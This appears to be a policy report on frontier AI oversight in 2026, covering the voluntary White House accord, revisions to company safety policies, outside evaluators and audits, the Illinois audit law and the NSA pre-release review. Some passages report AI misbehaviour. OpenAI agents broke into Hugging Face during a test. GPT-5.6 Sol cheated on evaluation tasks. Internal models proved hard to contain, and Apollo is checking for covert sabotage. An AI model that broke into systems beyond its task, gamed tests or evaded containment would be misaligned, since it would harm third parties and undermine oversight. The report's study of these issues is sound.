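- **Internal controls** that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
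- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls as well. How independent such auditors can be is a separate problem.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This resembles the way banks and other large companies manage financial risk. It would probably require more change from some signatories than from others. OpenAI already had a safety committee, while Anthropic's policy gives the comparable role to the whole board and the trust. The published points do not specify who should approve a release. A company could adopt all four layers and still let its chief executive decide, with a committee that hears about problems after launch.

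The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House added two on 3 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for deciding what they should measure, so the companies may well choose auditors with the wrong skills.

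A company that misses either date faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and thought that AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools but did not name any members. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

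### Do the rules hold under commercial pressure?

Companies have sometimes made real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public although its policy did not require this. OpenAI delayed Astra, paused some frontier training for two weeks, and held back its large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, a substantial expense for a company whose growth depends on computing power.

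OpenAI's pause followed a public failure, which weakens it as evidence that internal governance works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If this is right, staff had seen the problem, but OpenAI did not act on their warnings until another company had been harmed.

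The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right, and the framework does not protect the team's size or budget.

Companies have also loosened their rules. The clearest case is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. In the original version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

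Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the careful company will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. This might be correct, but the argument applies whenever competition is strong, which is when a promise to pause would matter. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments, which suggests that the original promise was never as firm as it looked.

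Anthropic replaced its earlier promise with two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, provided it has strong evidence that all those with such models have contained the risk. Neither promise covers perhaps the most likely situation, in which several companies are at a similar stage and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic could still choose to pause then, and the board and the trust would have to approve going ahead if the case for it relied heavily on marginal risk.

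The changes have not all gone in the same direction. Anthropic's log of changes records that an April 2026 revision gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The log also records that in 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and responded partly by extending the deadline to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and argued, reasonably, that the extra time would prevent rushed testing, but a regulator would not normally let a company respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

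*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. The company moved persuasion to its ordinary usage rules because the risk did not fit its new definition of severe harm. A year later, harmful manipulation reappeared among the risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This suggests that outside rules can keep a risk on a company's list after its executives have lost interest in tracking it, though listing a risk does not guarantee strong safeguards.

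The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who make these release decisions, have both suggested that no company could slow down alone without action by regulators, according to Semafor. They have an interest in sharing the burden with their competitors, but they are also admitting that their own frameworks have limits.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

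OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The point about internal use is a good one, because a model that helps build its successors could do harm without reaching the public. But in their replies, neither company committed to a particular delay or named anyone who could impose one.

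Staff opinion is limited evidence of how dangerous a model is, but better evidence of whether the people closest to the process trust it. Both companies let employees report possible breaches of the framework, but an employee may think a release is too dangerous even if it follows every rule. At Anthropic, that objection can go into the internal comments on a Risk Report, which the board and the trust receive after the two officers have decided.

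## Who checks the company's evidence?

Most of the evidence behind a release decision comes from the company that wants to release the model. Outsiders can check this evidence, but people use the words "evaluation" and "audit" for three different jobs:

- testing the model, to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold
- checking that the company followed its own rules, for example that it ran the tests its safety framework requires and that the right people approved the results
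- judging whether those rules are good enough

A company with a weak framework can follow every rule in it and still release a dangerous model. So far, outside evaluators have mostly tested models. METR also reviews companies' risk reports, checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### What evaluators get to see

Evaluators often have to work fast. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures do not prove that evaluators are getting less time, because different organisations were running different tests.

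When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version with its guardrails removed, and the model's unedited reasoning. The main measurement still failed, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but it meant relying on evidence from the company under review.

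OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. Both sides understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Independent evaluators have since gained much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

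OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI offers only the resources it thinks each assessment needs.

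| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, with its reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | Unpublished evidence and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can redact but, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, not veto |
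| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, for four months from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI's employees say unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, but doubts like those Axios reported among OpenAI's staff would still be among the hardest findings to publish.

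Companies have good reasons to limit access. METR's *Updates* page records that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target.

### A review that contradicted the company

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with that survey.

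The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. The form also described the abilities in question as ones Anthropic did not expect to see soon, which may have encouraged low answers.

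Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR (2026) found the evidence in the report inadequate and said that, on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It eventually agreed because of its own evaluations and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. The review came too late to affect the release, and a reviewer working before the release would not have had evidence from months of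 public use.

A second disagreement followed in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the two versions said about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement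 may well have been correct, but it sounded more certain than the company was, and outsiders could not have known this without METR's access.

These two reviews concern automated research. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so readers can infer little from its findings about the quality of the evidence in those sections.

### The Illinois audit law

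Companies agreed to all of these reviews voluntarily. Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large developers, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The state's House passed it 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but the audit requirement starts a year later.

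The duty applies to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the law applies if a company develops, deploys or operates such a model wholly or partly in Illinois. It will therefore probably cover every large American developer.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its safety framework, which must cover certain subjects, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. That is accurate for compliance, but the company writes the framework, so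 an auditor could find that it had complied fully with a poor set of rules.

The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It exempts some information from the state's public records law, so the public will probably learn less than the auditor. Violations carry civil penalties, but the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

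### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Clients usually pay financial auditors too, but those auditors work under accepted standards of competence and independence, which AI auditing does not yet have. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

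Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord requires outside auditors without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same requirement with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

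Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter requirements, so there is reason to be cautious about the remedies Desai favours, which include accreditation. Desai's description of the problem seems sound, though, because Anthropic, which would buy such services, described much the same gap.

Current evaluators vary a good deal in their independence. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies and needs their permission to see anything that is not public. Anthropic's partner Accenture, by contrast, helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will mainly report to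 OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

### Possible remedies

Under accreditation, a recognised body would check auditors' skills and independence before they could do the work. This could keep out unqualified firms and stop auditors from reviewing controls that they had designed. But organisations that might seek accreditation employ many of the people who know enough to write the standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to make outside assessments of leading AI companies rigorous, had contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors. Accreditation could also favour large assurance firms over the small research groups that are often best at testing models, and it would still leave clients choosing and paying their auditors.

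Pooled fees would mean that developers no longer paid their auditors directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the auditors. Illinois already requires large developers to pay fees, so a state could collect the money in a similar way. But if developers still chose their auditors, an auditor that wanted to be chosen again would have much the same reason to be lenient.

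A regulator could assign the auditors instead, or give the work to federally funded research centres. This would take the choice away from the developer, but the regulator would have to know which auditors were competent. In Illinois, the emergency management agency administers the law's reporting system, and it may have few AI specialists. Politicians might also press a regulator to appoint a lenient or hostile auditor. Anthropic's trust already has some power of this kind over reviews of Risk Reports, but the trust is part of the company's structure.

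Rotation would force companies to change auditors every few years, before the relationship became too comfortable. At present it might do more harm than good. METR used unpublished material from an earlier review when it assessed Anthropic's February report, and a new auditor would have had to start without it. There are also few organisations to rotate between, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

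Combining pooled fees with assignment by a regulator looks the most promising, with accreditation to help the regulator choose. But none of these remedies guarantees that the public will see the evidence. METR takes no money from Anthropic, yet Anthropic still redacted parts of METR's study of the research speed-up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. A legal right of this kind might help as much as changing who pays.

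### Why a yearly audit comes too late

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between April and November 2026. An annual audit that December would have examined all four decisions after the models were already public. If a company spreads its releases evenly over the year, each model will on average have been public for six months before the next audit. At the rate METR measured, time horizons roughly triple in six months.

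More frequent audits would help only a little. Desai points to a new commercial scheme for AI agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

An annual audit is better suited to finding out whether a company skips tests, keeps poor records or ignores its staff than to informing a decision about a particular launch. An executive deciding this week whether to launch a model cannot learn from last year's audit what that model can do. But the prospect of an audit may make executives more careful with each release.

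METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than the current practice of assessing one model at its public release. Its argument concerns misalignment, which can cause harm while a model is still in internal use. But the risk of misuse by outsiders rises sharply when a model is released publicly, so someone has to test the safeguards before then.

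## How does the US government review a model before release?

Normally, the US government can test a frontier model before its release only if the developer agrees. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 describes how such testing should work for models with strong hacking abilities, but doesn't give any agency the power to block a release. The detailed rules are in a framework that the administration completed in August and decided not to publish.

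### The steps in the order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, describes the review. It asks the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security to design the process. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

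The review starts by testing a model's advanced cyber abilities on a classified benchmark. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold is also classified, but officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The director of the NSA then makes the determination. The order is not entirely clear about whether the director decides only where the threshold lies or also whether each model has crossed it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it to mean that the director decides on each model. This seems right, since the order gives that job to no one else.

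Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a company could apparently follow the order and release the model publicly a day after its partners get it.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. Early access to Mythos Preview had the same aim, but Anthropic chose those partners itself. The order also tells Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If the NSA found in the first week that a model could break into a widely used system, the clearinghouse could help defenders fix the system before attackers had the model. But the Congressional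 Research Service noted in July that Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

Section 3 of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. According to Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order does not rely on an existing statute. The clause does not limit agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

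| Step | Who leads | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the benchmark and the framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, NIST |
| Determining what is covered | NSA director | National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, CISA director, others from the Department of War |
| Testing for up to 30 days | "The Federal Government"; no agency named | Nobody named |
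| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together; no agency named | Nobody named |
| Refusing a release | Nobody | Nobody |

### Why 30 days?

The draft that Trump declined to sign in May was almost identical but allowed up to 90 days. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints it in full and describes reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, objected at the last minute. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down in the race with China, and that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. Open Magazine's *Trump Administration Eyes Government Screening of Frontier AI Models Ahead of Launch* reports that some companies wanted a window of about 14 days.

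A LessWrong post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, says that shortening the review from 90 days was probably a good change for a voluntary scheme, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. OpenAI's later releases support this, since a 90-day review of GPT-6 Astra might have lasted until GPT-6.2 Astra was ready. A 14-day review would leave very little time to fix any problems the tests found. Thirty days looks like a reasonable compromise if the tests already exist.

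The order gives a number of days for the review, but as De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, it doesn't define when the count starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. The order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose review ran to 45 days could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

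### The August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present.

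The administration planned to give the details only to companies that took part, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the contents therefore comes from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework:

- covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term
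- leaves out open-weight models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public
- limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it
- gives the review to officials from several parts of the administration, not to a single office

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also cites three people familiar with the policy on the exemption for open-weight models. The two reports agree about the exemption, but they may share some sources.

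The order covers any model that passes a threshold of ability, even if many others have already passed it, while the leaked definition's term "state-of-the-art" compares a model with its competitors. Under the leaked definition, a model that matched last year's leaders could be as dangerous as they were and still fall outside the review. That may be acceptable if defenders have used the year to repair their systems, but a reviewer would need to check whether they had.

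It is also unclear whose employees' access would be limited. If the rule applies to the developer's staff, it is a strong restriction, since companies often use a new model internally for weeks before launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If it applies only to government employees, it is an ordinary precaution against theft. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

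Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. Tests of an early version can miss abilities that later training adds. But a company has less time to change a nearly finished model, and more money depends on its launch date.

CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

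### Which models went through the review?

The administration was reviewing models before the framework was ready. It worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's general launch on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

It is much harder to tell what happened after 4 August because there is no public record of reviews. Outsiders cannot know whether GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 went through the framework, or how long any review took.

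OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September for a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying subscribers due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The government would have needed the model by 4 August, the day companies met to go through the framework, to complete a full 30-day review before those organisations got it. This is possible, but a shorter review seems at least as likely. OpenAI's own safety work had also slowed the release, so the delay does not show that the government was reviewing the model.

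### CAISI and the NSA

Before the order, CAISI was the main federal body for testing frontier models. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta or Nvidia, which attended the August meeting.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the bodies to consult on the design of the process, but not among those to consult on the NSA director's determination. Officials could still ask CAISI to run tests, and it would be odd if they didn't, given its experience, but the order doesn't require them to use the results.

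The NSA knows about attacks and weaknesses that civilian testers may never hear of. CAISI has working relationships with the developers and can already test in classified settings, so secrecy alone is not a reason to leave it out. CAISI could sensibly run most of the tests, with the NSA adding those that depend on secret knowledge. The public evidence does not show whether they divide the work this way.

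Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. It cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser about these reports, according to his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

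Pausing publication for a few months might be justified while officials decide which results would help attackers. A permanent halt would be a loss, because CAISI's reports gave researchers and companies a government assessment they could read and criticise, and the NSA is unlikely to publish a substitute.

Some people wanted the government to rely on CAISI from the start. In May, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers voluntarily share models that have materially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, and the institute feared that later administrations would use a formal checkpoint as a political tool. The order also made sharing voluntary and set a period of a few weeks, but it gave the most important decision to an intelligence agency.

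Capacity may be a bigger problem than the choice of agency. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would need or which organisations should do the technical work. The agencies also had only 60 days to develop the benchmark, while AISI needed five months for Zero Energy alone, so the agencies probably had to start with existing tests.

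### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. If the benchmark is flawed, nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to notice. Even careful testers make mistakes. AISI misconfigured its router, and outsiders could account for the error only because AISI disclosed it.

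The federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff. They work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so AI developers don't fund them. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

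This would avoid one problem with company-funded audits, because the assessors would have no client with a model to launch. But they would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important sponsor that its threshold was wrong. They would be more useful for finding technical errors than for questioning policy. Outside assessment would also take time, as the federation acknowledges, but the centres could avoid using up the 30 days by checking the benchmark between releases.

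Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* criticises the choice of an intelligence agency as the main evaluator. One concern is that the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to use a powerful hacking model as well as assess it. The order calls for requirements on how the government may use the models it receives, which could prevent such use, but the framework is secret, so the public cannot tell whether it does.

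There are good reasons to keep part of the benchmark secret. A company that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and publishing them might reveal weaknesses in real systems. De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold in general terms and keeping the methods classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published limits on encryption strength and computer performance so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret.

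The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a manufacturer knows a chip's speed from its design, whereas an AI developer learns what a model can do only by testing it. De Mooy suggests combining a simple public screen, such as training compute, with tests of dangerous abilities. The government could also describe the relevant abilities in words, for example "can break into a well-defended company network without human help". Developers could then judge roughly whether their models would be covered, while attackers would learn almost nothing useful.

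### Only hacking ability counts

Section 3 measures only cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes whether models share human values, to security against threats such as cyberattack.

The gap may be smaller in practice because general-purpose models tend to improve in many fields together. The most capable model in biology will often be among the best at hacking too, and so meet the threshold anyway. The leaked definition also refers to national security risks in general. However, a model that enters the review may not be tested for every danger. If the benchmark covers only cyberattack, the NSA could spend 30 days with a model without learning whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

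It makes sense to start with cyberattack capabilities, because they are easier to test safely than biological ones. A separate article in Just Security calls the benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing frontier models, because it could measure when a model has passed a dangerous threshold. But ease of testing is a weak reason for testing only cyberattack capabilities, particularly as companies already test for biological risks under their own rules.

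### Secret rules and large companies

On 9 September, more than 25 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included conservative and free-market groups, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and the liberal Center for American Progress. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that some parts may need to stay secret. It argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and could let the companies under review shape the review to suit themselves.

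*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies on 4 August, so the exclusion was not complete. The White House said it was engaging with "many more" partners than the three leading labs. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. That statement explains why the administration may withhold the framework, but not what harm publishing it would do.

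The objection is fairly weak for developers of open-weight models, which the framework exempts, and for companies far behind the frontier, which it probably won't cover. It is much stronger for a company that is catching up with a closed model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can plan a launch around rules they helped revise, while a new competitor may not know that its model is covered until it asks, perhaps a few weeks before its planned release. A 30-day delay would also hurt a young company with one product more than it would hurt Google.

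Secrecy about how trusted partners are chosen also has a commercial effect. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. A bank or security company on the list gets better tools than its competitors. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives a hypothetical political example, in which the government secretly gives the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public could not rule it out under the present arrangement. Publishing the criteria would take little work. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST write them, based on what each partner does.

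### How voluntary is it?

A company can legally decline to take part, but the Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because companies have seen how the administration treats those that displease it. The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to The Journal, OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

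The government is also a large customer. On 5 June, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A developer that wants this business has a strong reason not to refuse the NSA, which belongs to the department that would award many of the contracts. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Few executives would want to risk similar treatment by declining a review, although that dispute was about contract terms rather than testing and so is only indirect evidence of how the government would respond.

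Some of the pressure may be harmless. De Mooy suggests that the government could let companies advertise that a model has completed the 30-day review, which would reward participation without threatening anyone. Companies also benefit from the review, since the NSA may find a weakness that their own testers missed.

The opposite criticism is that the scheme is too weak. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join, and the second Just Security article argues that the administration undermined its own benchmark by not making it binding. Both criticisms can be right, because a company with large federal contracts may feel unable to refuse an unreasonable request, while one that sells nothing to the government could ignore a reasonable one. A law could reduce both problems by requiring every covered developer to take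 part and limiting what the government may ask.

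## What happened when the US government intervened in two releases?

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to new models from two American companies. On 12 June, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting down both models for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at officials' request. Officials had seen what the models could do before either launch, so a lack of access did not cause the interventions.

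### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Like the later 5.1 versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which was for the public, had stronger safeguards than Mythos, which was for vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a risky request, they passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

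In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that no safeguards could stop every jailbreak, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

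Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over the earlier Mythos model. The government had approved 111 organisations to receive it, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

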